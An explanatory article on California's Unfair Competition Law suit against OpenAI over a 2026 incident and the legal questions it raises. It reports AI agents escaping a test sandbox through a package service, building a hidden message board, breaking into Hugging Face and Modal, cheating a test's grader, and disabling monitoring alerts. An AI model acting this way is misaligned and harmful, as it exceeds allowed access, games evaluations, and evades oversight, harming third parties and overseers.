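# Unfair Competition Law claims in California v. OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach

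## The Hugging Face breach and California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in San Francisco Superior Court. The case concerns a cyberattack in July in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI lacked adequate safeguards when testing models it knew were dangerous, and that it misled the public about its precautions. Bonta relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business acts and practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers unreasonable interference with a right or interest common to a community. The allegations are unproven. OpenAI objects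 that the state has singled it out for a problem that every major AI developer has faced.

### Agents, sandboxes and the test

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to work through a task by itself over many steps. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint similarly defines an agent as software that uses AI models and tools to perform tasks with limited human direction. A chatbot returns text for a person to read, but an agent can also run programs, edit files and contact other computers, so its errors can affect other people's machines.

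For this reason developers test agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a model under test away from outside systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's public account of the July events, describes its sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that limit what code a model can run and what it can reach outside. For some tasks OpenAI also switched off internet access but kept one narrow channel open, an internal service that let agents install software packages. The agents eventually got out through that service.

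ExploitGym, the test that led to the breach, measures how well a model can attack software. In each task, an agent must exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden answer, known as a flag. Some tasks may have no known solution, and before July no OpenAI model had answered 198 of the 898 correctly. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it puts on its public products so that it could see the models' full capability.

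### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI says the first signs came in May, when an agent in a training run left a note in the package service for other agents. The service gradually became a message board, although OpenAI had not enabled communication between agents in many of these runs. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. Heavy agent traffic knocked the service out on 4 July. Security staff opened an incident the next day and later rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the message board. The leaders handling that incident did not yet know that the board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new board and internet access.

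Over the following days their activity spread to other companies. On 9 July an agent took over a customer's application on Modal, an AI cloud platform. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet, and by 11 July agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. They then reached dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Most of this activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, but agents running on another of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part.

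The numbers that recur in the case come from different investigators. Greenblatt (2026), of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the number of agents using the message board between 7 and 13 July at about 1,200, and the number that joined the attack on Hugging Face at 700. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), he was one of three outside researchers who worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. The other two worked for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI set the dates that counted as the incident, so the 1,200 figure does not cover the earlier message board of May and June. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents working on the test, and that the 1,200 exchanged more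 than 70,000 messages and files.

Hugging Face counted the actions, first reporting more than 17,000 logged events in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Its later technical timeline, which a forum user quotes at length (skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*), reports about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July and an intrusion of roughly two and a half days inside the company's infrastructure. The log spans about four and a half days, probably because it also includes the preparatory activity at Modal. According to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026), the state's complaint repeats the 1,200 agents, the 700 and the 17,600 actions, so it is not a separate count.

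It took longer to establish why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the models had been looking for the test's solutions in Hugging Face's production database, and Hugging Face also described the intrusion as an attempt to get answers to a cybersecurity test. According to the August account, however, most of the agents already had the correct flags, using a shortcut they had worked out from public code. But some had read that the grader would check how an agent had found its flag, and many kept attacking Hugging Face to pass that check. OpenAI's version of the grader contained no such check, so the effort could not have raised their scores. Greenblatt gives a similar account, in which the agents had a cheat that worked across the whole test within four hours and then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting it.

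The motive matters to the lawsuit because the complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". AI systems have long found ways to score well on a task without doing it as intended, and OpenAI itself points to an example from a decade ago, so cheating was predictable. It is much more debatable whether OpenAI should have predicted that hundreds of agents would get into another company's servers in order to cheat. OpenAI says that it had tested and validated the sandbox, and that the agents got out through previously unknown flaws in third-party software. That helps its defence, while the warning signs in May and early July help the state.

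The two sides also give different accounts of how OpenAI found out. Bonta alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it of the attack, days later. According to OpenAI's published account, an internal security alert on 19 July led its staff to the agents. They linked the agents' activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and then notified the company, which had publicly disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. Even by this account, the alert came six days after the last action in Hugging Face's log. OpenAI concedes that its automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning did not cover this test. It says the monitoring system it was using by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

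Hugging Face said that the agents accessed five customer datasets and that the intrusion affected no other customer-facing models, datasets, hosted applications or packages, Xinhua reported. OpenAI said that its own customers' data and services were unaffected. From 13 to 19 July, however, agents also got back into OpenAI's internal network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. The known harm to customers is modest relative to the size of the attack, so much of the complaint concerns the danger of what such agents could do next time and who should bear the cost of guarding against them.

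### The other incidents

Bonta argues that the July attack would be "concerning enough" on its own but was one of several. The California Attorney General's Office also lists the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and unauthorised access to, and cyberattacks on, databases of widely used code, informational websites and foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information. It does not name the country in that passage.

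EconoTimes describes two of these episodes, which appear later in the complaint. The state alleges that in May and June agents uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a public code library for the Ruby programming language, and made roughly 17,000 edits to DseWiki. RubyGems suspended new registrations from 12 to 16 May, and its administrators removed more than 500 packages. EconoTimes reports the suspension separately from the uploads and does not establish that OpenAI's agents were the only cause or that they uploaded all the removed packages.

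The complaint's broadest allegation is that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which it says OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office. Xinhua reports that the complaint compares this total with the 27 such incidents OpenAI had disclosed publicly, which would leave more than 50 undisclosed. A loss-of-control incident here is any event in which agents acted outside the limits their developer had set, from an agent reading a forbidden web page to a swarm seizing a company's servers. The total is therefore evidence that the problem recurred, but it gives little indication of how serious the typical incident was. OpenAI said in a July update that its review up to that point had found nothing else on the scale or severity of the Hugging Face breach.

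### The state's investigation

Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September. On 30 September he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes an inquiry into incidents that resulted from the operations of OpenAI and its models. Bonta sued less than seven weeks after serving the subpoena.

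What OpenAI handed over in those weeks is in dispute. The complaint, which refers to multiple "subpoenas", alleges that the company "thwarted" the investigation and refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes the state as saying it received "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications that described selected incidents in general terms. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, interprets the state's allegations as an accusation of repeated obstruction.

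OpenAI says that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and will continue to. The two positions are closer than they sound, since the figure of more than 80 came from OpenAI itself. The state objects that it got the number without the details. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a passage of the complaint in which Bonta says that the true extent of the company's legal violations is unknown because of its lack of transparency. That is a useful argument for demanding documents, but also an admission that the state sued before it had the full facts.

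### The complaint

The plaintiff is the People of the State of California, the state's formal name when the attorney general sues on its behalf. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, the organisation's nonprofit side; OpenAI Group PBC, its for-profit public benefit corporation; and "Does 1–100", placeholders for parties the state may name later. The People make their factual allegations "on information and belief", meaning they believe them to be true but don't claim first-hand knowledge. The copy of the complaint that the attorney general's office published has no case number.

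The complaint's caption cites the UCL (Business and Professions Code section 17200 and following) and a public nuisance statute (Civil Code section 3494). Much of the argument for both claims contrasts OpenAI's statements with its conduct. The People allege that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and had repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure sandboxes. They allege that it nonetheless failed to follow its own internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its defences were too weak. Bonta blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

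Boone reports that the complaint also cites two items from after the breach: OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and a research report a month later which found that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. These items support the claim that the danger is continuing, which matters for a plaintiff who wants a court to control future conduct, but they cannot show what OpenAI knew in July.

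The People ask the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and to abate (end) the public nuisance. They also seek civil penalties of $2,500 for each UCL violation proved at trial against each defendant, which would go to the government and are meant to punish and deter. Finally, they seek restitution of money or property that OpenAI obtained improperly and disgorgement (surrender) of any profits from the alleged violations. The California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the announcement of the suit, emphasized that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

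### OpenAI's reply and the state of the case

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company "over a challenge that has been identified by every major AI lab". In a fuller statement, which Smalley quotes from the broadcaster CNBC, the company said that since the breach it had published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and set up a framework for disclosing further cases. OpenAI uses "misalignment" to mean models acting against their instructions or their developers' goals, and said it took the problem seriously.

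The statement does not deny the breach, which OpenAI had already acknowledged in its August report. OpenAI wrote there that the incident "should never have occurred" and that an internal team had seen early signs of it. The statement does not address the allegation that OpenAI misled the public before July, or the gap between 27 disclosed incidents and more than 80. A court may accept that the problem is hard because other companies have had the same difficulty, but that does not answer a charge of deception, which depends on what OpenAI told people about its own precautions.

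After filing the lawsuit, Bonta used his weekly newsletter to again accuse OpenAI of disregarding "red flags" and putting growth and speed ahead of safety, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (23 November 2026).

Other states had already acted against OpenAI, mostly over its chatbot. Florida sued in June over a product that, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office, encourages self-harm and violence. In early August, 15 state attorneys general led by Iowa's wrote to OpenAI about the breach, demanding that it preserve its records, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Eight more states sued on 14 October, mainly over harms similar to those in Florida's complaint. Their suits also cite the Hugging Face incident, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard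 and Hendrix, 2026) notes that Iowa's includes a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents.

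## How the Unfair Competition Law works

Companies can use the Unfair Competition Law against each other. Since 1933, California's public prosecutors have also been able to bring unfair competition cases against businesses that harm or mislead the public, whether or not a competitor is harmed.

Before that year, the state's Civil Code barred courts from issuing an injunction (an order to do something or stop doing it) to enforce a criminal law, except in a case of nuisance. Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye (2020) recounted in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration, Inc. v. Superior Court of Alameda County* that the legislature widened the exception to include "unfair competition", which it defined to include unfair or fraudulent business practices and misleading advertising. The attorney general, district attorneys and private parties could all ask for an injunction. For more than forty years, the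 same section of the Civil Code named both nuisance and unfair competition, the two claims Bonta brought against OpenAI.

The vague wording was deliberate. Cantil-Sakauye, quoting earlier rulings, wrote that the legislature wanted courts to be able to deal with "new schemes which the fertility of man's invention would contrive". The wording closely follows the Federal Trade Commission Act, the federal statute against unfair and deceptive business conduct, and California judges often look to federal decisions for guidance. The legislature added civil penalties in 1972, after Evelle Younger, then attorney general, argued that an injunction without a penalty did not deter future consumer fraud.

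Competition in the ordinary sense matters most when one company sues another. In *Cel-Tech* (1999), a seller of mobile phones accused a network operator of selling handsets below cost. The California Supreme Court held that a competitor who complains of unfairness must show a threat to competition of the kind antitrust law guards against. The court expressly limited that rule to competitors. In consumer cases, the appeal courts are divided among three tests of unfairness, none of which requires harm to a rival.

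### The three prongs

California's Business and Professions Code section 17200 defines unfair competition to include "any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". It also covers "unfair, deceptive, untrue or misleading advertising" and any act prohibited by the state's False Advertising Law. Lawyers call "unlawful", "unfair" and "fraudulent" the three prongs of the law, and conduct that meets any one of them counts as unfair competition.

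A practice is unlawful if it breaks another law, known as the borrowed law. For example, the California Supreme Court accepted that a plaintiff had properly alleged unfair competition by claiming that the grocery chain Lucky violated section 308 of the Penal Code, which bans tobacco sales to minors.

A practice can be unfair even if no specific law forbids it, if a court finds its harm to the public unjustified. Cantil-Sakauye mentioned the possible example of a bank agreeing to modify a customer's home loan while still pursuing foreclosure.

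A practice is fraudulent under the UCL if it is likely to deceive members of the public. The same test applies to false advertising claims. In one false advertising case, a California appeals court allowed a claim over gummy vitamins sold under the name One A Day, because tiny print on the back told buyers to take two.

Attorney General Bonta's office often combines the prongs in a single claim. Its December 2025 *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Restitution, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses Hyundai and Kia of selling cars that thieves could start with a screwdriver and a USB connector. The UCL claim alleges a breach of a federal vehicle safety standard, misleading statements about theft protection, and a failure to fit immobilisers that almost every other new car had. These correspond roughly to the unlawful, fraudulent and unfair prongs. The complaint also calls the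 thefts "entirely foreseeable", a phrase Bonta now uses about the attack on Hugging Face.

The car case also concerns weak safeguards that allowed someone else to do the damage. But the people who lost their cars were mostly the carmakers' own customers. Hugging Face did not suffer its losses as a buyer of an OpenAI product, so the state needs a broader view of whom the law protects. Section 17200 helps the state because it does not mention customers. The Hyundai complaint is still only a set of allegations, so it shows how Bonta's office builds such a case but not whether a court would accept it.

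OpenAI could also dispute that an internal test is a "business act or practice", especially a test of an unreleased research model. The state has a fairly strong answer, because testing is part of how OpenAI develops the products it sells, and the test also involved GPT-5.6 Sol. The California Supreme Court has called the statute's language "sweeping".

### Who may sue

*Business and Professions Code section 17204* lists who can bring a UCL case. The list includes the attorney general, district attorneys, and certain county counsels and city attorneys, including the city attorneys of cities with more than 750,000 people. These officials all sue in the name of the People. A private plaintiff must be someone who "has suffered injury in fact and has lost money or property" because of the unfair competition. Public officials do not have to meet that condition, so Attorney General Bonta does not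 have to show that any Californian lost money when OpenAI's agents escaped.

Private plaintiffs did not have to meet the loss requirement until voters approved Proposition 64 in November 2004. Before then, the 1933 law let them sue for "the general public" as well as for themselves. Proposition 64 also amended the California Legislature's *Ca. Bus. and Prof. Code § 17203*, which requires private plaintiffs who seek relief on behalf of others to meet the loss requirement and follow the rules for class actions. The section exempts the attorney general and the other public prosecutors from both requirements.

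Private plaintiffs can seek an injunction and restitution, but only public prosecutors can obtain civil penalties, under section 17206. Nobody can obtain damages under the UCL. Barmann (2026) wrote in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* that the state was seeking "monetary damages", but the money it seeks is penalties, restitution and disgorgement. Hugging Face could probably show that it lost money dealing with the intrusion, but it could not recover that money through a UCL suit.

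### The private suit against five AI developers

Four days before Bonta sued, the nonprofits Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI filed their own UCL case in the same court. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with the July breach, then turns to a much larger danger, arguing that the companies are building systems they cannot control. It relies heavily on warnings from the companies' own executives, including a 2015 remark by Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world".

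The groups want two injunctions, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would stop the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best they had on the day of filing. The other would stop them from letting AI systems independently conduct or direct research into more capable ones. Bonta seeks less injunctive relief, but he also seeks penalties, which the groups cannot get.

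Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), a blog post about the complaint, lists five practices that the groups call unlawful. Two of them, which concern systems that hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control, overlap with Bonta's allegations. The other three go well beyond what happened to Hugging Face: deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence, and letting AI systems improve themselves.

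As private plaintiffs, the groups must also show a loss of their own. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reported for the Associated Press that they claim they diverted resources from other planned work to address the potential harms of each company's models. EconoTimes attributes the claim more narrowly to Irreplaceable Education Fund, which, according to the complaint, shifted resources to AI risks.

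California courts have accepted arguments of this kind from organisations that spent staff time countering a harmful practice, provided that the time went to more than preparing to sue. The difficulty here is showing, as the law requires, that the groups spent their resources "as a result of" the unfair competition, because the defendants can reply that advocacy groups choose their own campaigns. That reply is stronger against a group such as The Alliance for Secure AI, which would presumably work on AI anyway, than against one that had to drop an unrelated project. The groups must also connect their spending to each of the five developers, whose incidents and safeguards differed.

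Bonta does not face this argument. Dismissing the private suit because the groups had lost nothing would not weaken the People's right to sue, even though both cases rely on the same statute and some of the same events.

### What the People must prove, and to whom

The People's UCL claim is civil, so they have to prove that their version of events is more likely than not. They do not have to meet the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

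The state also generally does not have to show that OpenAI intended to do wrong. This matters in a case about autonomous agents, since nobody suggests that OpenAI's staff told them to attack Hugging Face. The state can argue that the unfair practice was running the test without adequate safeguards. For the fraudulent prong, it does not have to find someone who believed a false statement and acted on it. The False Advertising Law is slightly more demanding, because it covers only statements that the speaker knew, or with reasonable care should have known, were untrue or misleading. Bonta pleaded a separate claim under that law against Hyundai and Kia, but the caption of his complaint against OpenAI does not cite it.

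Intent can still matter under the unlawful prong. For example, if the borrowed law forbids only knowing conduct, the People would have to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. Even where intent does not affect whether OpenAI violated the UCL, a judge can consider how wilful the misconduct was when setting a penalty.

A judge will decide the UCL claim without a jury, under the California Supreme Court's decision in *Nationwide Biweekly*. In that case, the district attorneys of four counties sued a company that offered to help people pay off their mortgages sooner, alleging that it misled customers about its fees and the likely savings. The trial judge refused the company's demand for a jury, but the Court of Appeal held that a jury should decide whether the company had broken the law, relying on a 1987 US Supreme Court decision about federal civil penalties. The California Supreme Court reversed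 that ruling in April 2020.

Cantil-Sakauye reasoned that the federal right to a civil jury does not bind state courts, and that California's constitution protects juries only in cases comparable to those that had them in 1850. The UCL began as a way to obtain injunctions, which judges have always decided alone. Its broad standards also call for the kind of judgement that courts have traditionally exercised in equity, the branch of law concerned with flexible remedies such as injunctions. She added that a judge, unlike a jury, must explain the decision in writing if either side asks, which helps appeal courts review it and other businesses learn what to avoid.

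That last reason is especially strong here because there is little precedent on how a company should contain AI agents during a test. Other developers could learn from a written decision which safeguards the judge found inadequate. But the court limited its ruling to the UCL and the False Advertising Law, so the ruling alone does not determine who tries the public nuisance claim.

### The time limit

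*CA Bus & Prof Code § 17208* (2023) gives plaintiffs four years to sue from the date a claim accrues, which is normally when the wrong is complete. Bonta sued four months after the breach, so his claims about the 2026 incidents are within the limit. The limit could affect claims about safety statements made before 16 November 2022, which was four years before he sued and two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

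In *Aryeh v. Canon Business Solutions* (2013), the California Supreme Court held that the usual exceptions to time limits apply to UCL claims, according to the law firm Seyfarth. Under the discovery rule, the four-year period may start only when the plaintiff learns, or should have learned, of the wrong. Under the continuous accrual doctrine, each new violation in a series can start its own four-year period. By the state's account, OpenAI first warned about AI-powered cyberattacks nearly a decade ago. Bonta does not need to treat those early warnings as violations, because he can use them as evidence of what the company knew when it ran its tests in 2026.

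### Conduct in California, victims elsewhere

OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, and much of the conduct at issue probably took place in California, but many of the victims were elsewhere. The nonprofits' complaint cites press reports that OpenAI's agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and gained access to an Australian government healthcare database.

California courts presume that a state statute governs only conduct inside the state unless the legislature indicates otherwise, and they apply that presumption to the UCL. The 1933 version referred to unfair competition "within this State". The current law, as Bonta's office summarises it in the Hyundai complaint, allows an injunction against any person who engages in unfair competition. That summary doesn't include the words "within this State", but the presumption applies without them.

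The state's best argument is that the wrongful acts were OpenAI's own decisions. If its staff in California chose the safeguards, started the tests and issued the safety statements, applying the UCL regulates conduct in California, even though the damage spread abroad. A contrary rule would let a company based in the state cause harm abroad without being subject to the state's consumer law.

OpenAI can reply that a decision at head office is not always the unlawful act. If the People's theory depends on agents breaking into a computer, the break-in arguably happened where that computer was, and the cloud test environment may have been in yet another place. If the theory depends on misleading the public, a California statute is harder to apply to readers of the statements in other states than to readers in California.

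The point will probably affect the size of the case more than its survival. Bonta's office sometimes separates Californians from other victims. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sues Chrome Holding Co* (2026) announced a UCL case over a data breach at the genetic testing company 23andMe, and counted 855,541 Californians among the nearly 7 million affected users in the United States, or about one in eight. In the Hyundai case, where some defendants are based in South Korea, Alabama and Georgia, the complaint alleges that the violations occurred throughout California. In the OpenAI case, by contrast, the defendant is in California and the victims are scattered, so the People will want to define each violation by something OpenAI did in the state.

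### Federal law

Congress can override, or preempt, state law, and it has considered doing so for AI. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025) describes three preemption efforts. In May 2025 congressional leaders considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws on AI and automated decision-making, but Congress dropped it in July. A provision proposed for that year's defence bill would have overridden state laws on the risks of AI, and 36 attorneys general signed a letter against it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications networks, also asked whether state limits on AI interfered with telecommunications services. Bonta and 23 other attorneys general replied that the FCC had no authority over AI.

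When Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026, a comprehensive AI bill was still before Congress. Barmann reported that it had not passed despite support from companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. A pending bill does not override state law, so OpenAI cannot currently use it as a defence.

Even a successful preemption bill might not affect the UCL. The three 2025 attempts targeted state laws about AI, while the UCL is a general statute that applies equally to car theft, vitamins and home loans. A court could reasonably see the OpenAI case as ordinary consumer protection. OpenAI would have a stronger preemption argument if an injunction specified in detail how it must test its models, because that would resemble AI regulation in practice. Claims under the unlawful prong are also more vulnerable to preemption if they rely on an AI-specific law, possibly SB 53, California's 2025 law on transparency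 and incident reporting by developers of the most advanced models. If Congress overrode that law, a claim based on it could fail while the rest of the case continued.

A UCL claim can be based on a violation of federal standards, as in the complaint against Hyundai and Kia, which relies on a vehicle safety rule. A new federal law on testing AI agents might therefore give California another basis for a UCL claim, unless Congress reserved enforcement to federal agencies. Such a law would be hard to apply to tests that OpenAI had run before it took effect.

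### Judicial restraint

Even if a judge has the power to hear the case, they might choose not to use all of it. The UCL's remedies are equitable, so courts have some discretion over granting them, and some California courts have turned away claims that would have required them to set complex policy or do a regulator's work.

OpenAI could argue that this is such a claim. To define adequate containment, a judge might have to decide how isolated a sandbox should be, when a model is too dangerous to test without safeguards, and how closely a company must watch thousands of agents. Specialists disagree about these questions. *Nationwide Biweekly* also gives OpenAI some support. Cantil-Sakauye noted that courts often rely on Federal Trade Commission guidelines to judge misleading advertising, and her long list covers subjects such as pricing, warranties and endorsements but includes no guidance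 on how to contain an AI agent.

The state can answer that the legislature wrote the UCL for conduct that no regulator had anticipated, so refusing to act because a practice is new would defeat the law's purpose. A judge could decide whether OpenAI followed its own policies, or whether its public statements matched what it did, by weighing evidence as in other cases, without having to design a safety regime. There is also no established regulator to defer to. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord in September that asks companies to commission outside safety checks but sets no mandatory timetable or sanction.

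This objection is strongest against any request for detailed testing rules, weaker against penalties, and weakest against the deception claim. In the Hyundai complaint, Bonta's office calls penalties "mandatory" for each act of unfair competition, so the People would have a reason to insist on them even if the judge were reluctant to supervise OpenAI's research. OpenAI could respond that *Nationwide Biweekly* treats the whole claim, including penalties, as equitable.

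The nonprofits face a harder version of the same problem. They want one judge to halt the development of more capable systems at five companies, largely because of harm that has not yet happened. Bonta can cite a completed attack and specific promises, and he can ask for a narrower order if the judge finds his first request too ambitious.

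## Unsafe agent testing as an unfair practice

No California statute specifies how a developer must build a sandbox, so the unfair prong is a natural basis for Bonta's challenge to how OpenAI ran its tests. Under it, he can ask a judge to find the testing unjustified even if it broke no specific rule. The complaint's introduction does not sort its facts by prong, so readers must partly infer which ones he will use to prove unfairness.

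### The state's argument

At the press conference announcing the suit, Bonta argued that OpenAI built dangerous models, tested them without adequate monitoring and controls, failed to contain them, and is responsible (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). He also rejected the notion that "we can pass off the blame to machines".

The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI's models can find new weaknesses in networks, break down defences quickly and carry out attacks on their own, and that OpenAI is "well aware" that they behave unpredictably. It says OpenAI nonetheless "deliberately omits or removes" the protections used in its public products when it trains and experiments with models. According to the complaint, OpenAI ran the models in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment" and, in the weeks before the attack, "ignored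 or missed" signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. The state alleges that this left governments, businesses and ordinary internet users to pay for their own protection against experiments they had no part in.

OpenAI accepts some of this, including the reduced safeguards and the gap in its automated monitoring. It disagrees more sharply about the sandbox, which it says the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. But the test measured how well models exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had left a channel open to the outside. So an escape through an unknown flaw was a fairly ordinary way for such a test to go wrong, even if no engineer could have identified the flaw beforehand.

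The state also alleges that OpenAI failed to implement the continuous, robust monitoring called for by its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its models, according to Headwaters Wire's AI-assisted report *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). A judge could assess this allegation by comparing the framework with what OpenAI did, instead of choosing between experts on good monitoring. Much would depend on the framework's wording, since a commitment to monitor models already in use might not apply to an internal test.

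### Cel-Tech and the three tests

Before 1999, California courts defined unfairness loosely, asking, for example, whether a practice offended public policy or was immoral, oppressive or substantially harmful to consumers. In *Cel-Tech*, the California Supreme Court found such definitions too vague for businesses to know what was allowed. But the court replaced them only for competitors who complain of anti-competitive conduct, and said its ruling did not address consumers' cases.

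The appeal courts then disagreed about how far to take the criticism. Some kept weighing a practice's harm against its usefulness. Others applied *Cel-Tech*'s requirement that unfairness be linked to a policy stated in law. A third group adopted the three-part test that Congress added to the Federal Trade Commission Act in 1994. The California Supreme Court had still not chosen among these approaches when it decided *Nationwide Biweekly* in 2020.

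When appellate decisions conflict, a trial judge may choose which to follow, so Bonta has good reason to prepare for all three tests. None of them was designed for a prosecutor suing over harm to strangers, but his case is much closer to a consumer's than to a competitor's.

*Cel-Tech* also recognised a safe harbour, which is not limited to claims between competitors. If the legislature has clearly permitted some conduct or barred claims over it, a plaintiff cannot use the UCL to challenge that conduct. The absence of a prohibition does not create a safe harbour, so OpenAI would need to find a law that permitted what it did or barred claims over it.

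### Weighing harm against usefulness

Under the balancing test, a judge compares the gravity of the harm to the victims with the usefulness of the conduct, and can consider the defendant's reasons and motives. It is the most flexible of the three tests and probably the best for the state.

According to Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026), the unnamed victims alleged in the complaint range from small businesses and educational institutions to international organisations, a federal agency, a police or similar agency, and city, state and foreign governments. The harm to most of them is much less clear. Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026), citing CNBC, quotes Bonta as saying that the 80 incidents involved "loss of control and access to third-party networks and websites".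 Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026) cautions that the total does not necessarily correspond to successful attacks on outside systems. These descriptions could both be right, since an agent can access a website it was supposed to avoid without damaging it.

The usefulness of the conduct depends on how the judge defines it. OpenAI has a respectable case if the judge weighs the whole testing programme against one breach, because measuring whether a new model can break into computers is valuable. But if the judge weighs only the decision to run the test with an open channel and incomplete monitoring, the only benefits are some saved time and money and perhaps a more realistic test. The state therefore has to define the conduct narrowly and say that it objects to the missing precautions, not to the research.

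OpenAI's response to the breach suggests that better precautions were available. *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Holtzclaw, 2026) quotes the company's August statement that it was creating more isolated sandboxes, restricting internet access and using more computing power to monitor the models' written reasoning. California's rules of evidence generally prevent a plaintiff from using precautions that a defendant took after an event to prove that the defendant was at fault, but they allow other uses, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the defendant denies it. OpenAI would therefore take a risk by telling the judge that stricter isolation was impractical in July.

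### Linking unfairness to a policy in law

The second approach requires a policy stated in a constitutional provision, a statute or a regulation. Bonta could cite the laws against unauthorised computer access, the public nuisance statute or SB 53. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would not be enough, because a company's internal policy is not law unless a statute gives it legal force.

To show that the testing was unfair, the state would not have to prove that OpenAI violated a statute. If a computer crime statute punishes only people who break in knowingly, a claim under the unlawful prong might fail, because OpenAI's staff did not know that their agents were inside Hugging Face. The state could still argue that the statute expresses a policy of keeping intruders out of other people's computers, and that OpenAI undermined that policy by carelessly testing agents skilled at hacking.

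OpenAI would reply that the legislature required knowledge for a reason, and that a judge who accepts carelessness as enough under the unfair prong in effect removes that requirement. This is a serious objection in any case built on a criminal statute, but it is weaker against a claim based on a policy that already covers careless conduct.

This approach would make OpenAI's safety arguments less useful, because once the state shows that a practice offends a policy grounded in law, the practice's benefits matter less than they would under a balancing test.

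### The federal three-part test

Under the test modelled on federal law, a practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they could not reasonably have avoided and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The Federal Trade Commission has long applied this reasoning to companies with careless data security. That history helps Bonta, although those companies typically exposed their own customers' data, whereas OpenAI's agents targeted another company's.

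Substantial injury is the hardest element for the state to prove. Only five customer datasets were involved, and OpenAI says its own customers lost nothing. Hugging Face does not seem to have suffered lasting commercial damage either, since Nvidia bought it in September for roughly $13 billion, according to the report reproduced by Slashdot. Whatever Hugging Face spent on investigating and repairing the breach was a cost to a business, and the test concerns consumers. The state would do better to add up small harms to many people, which federal practice allows, but it would need evidence from the other incidents.

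Congress's version also covers practices "likely to cause" substantial injury, which would let the state rely on damage such agents could have done. California courts usually state the test without those words, so OpenAI could argue that only actual injury counts.

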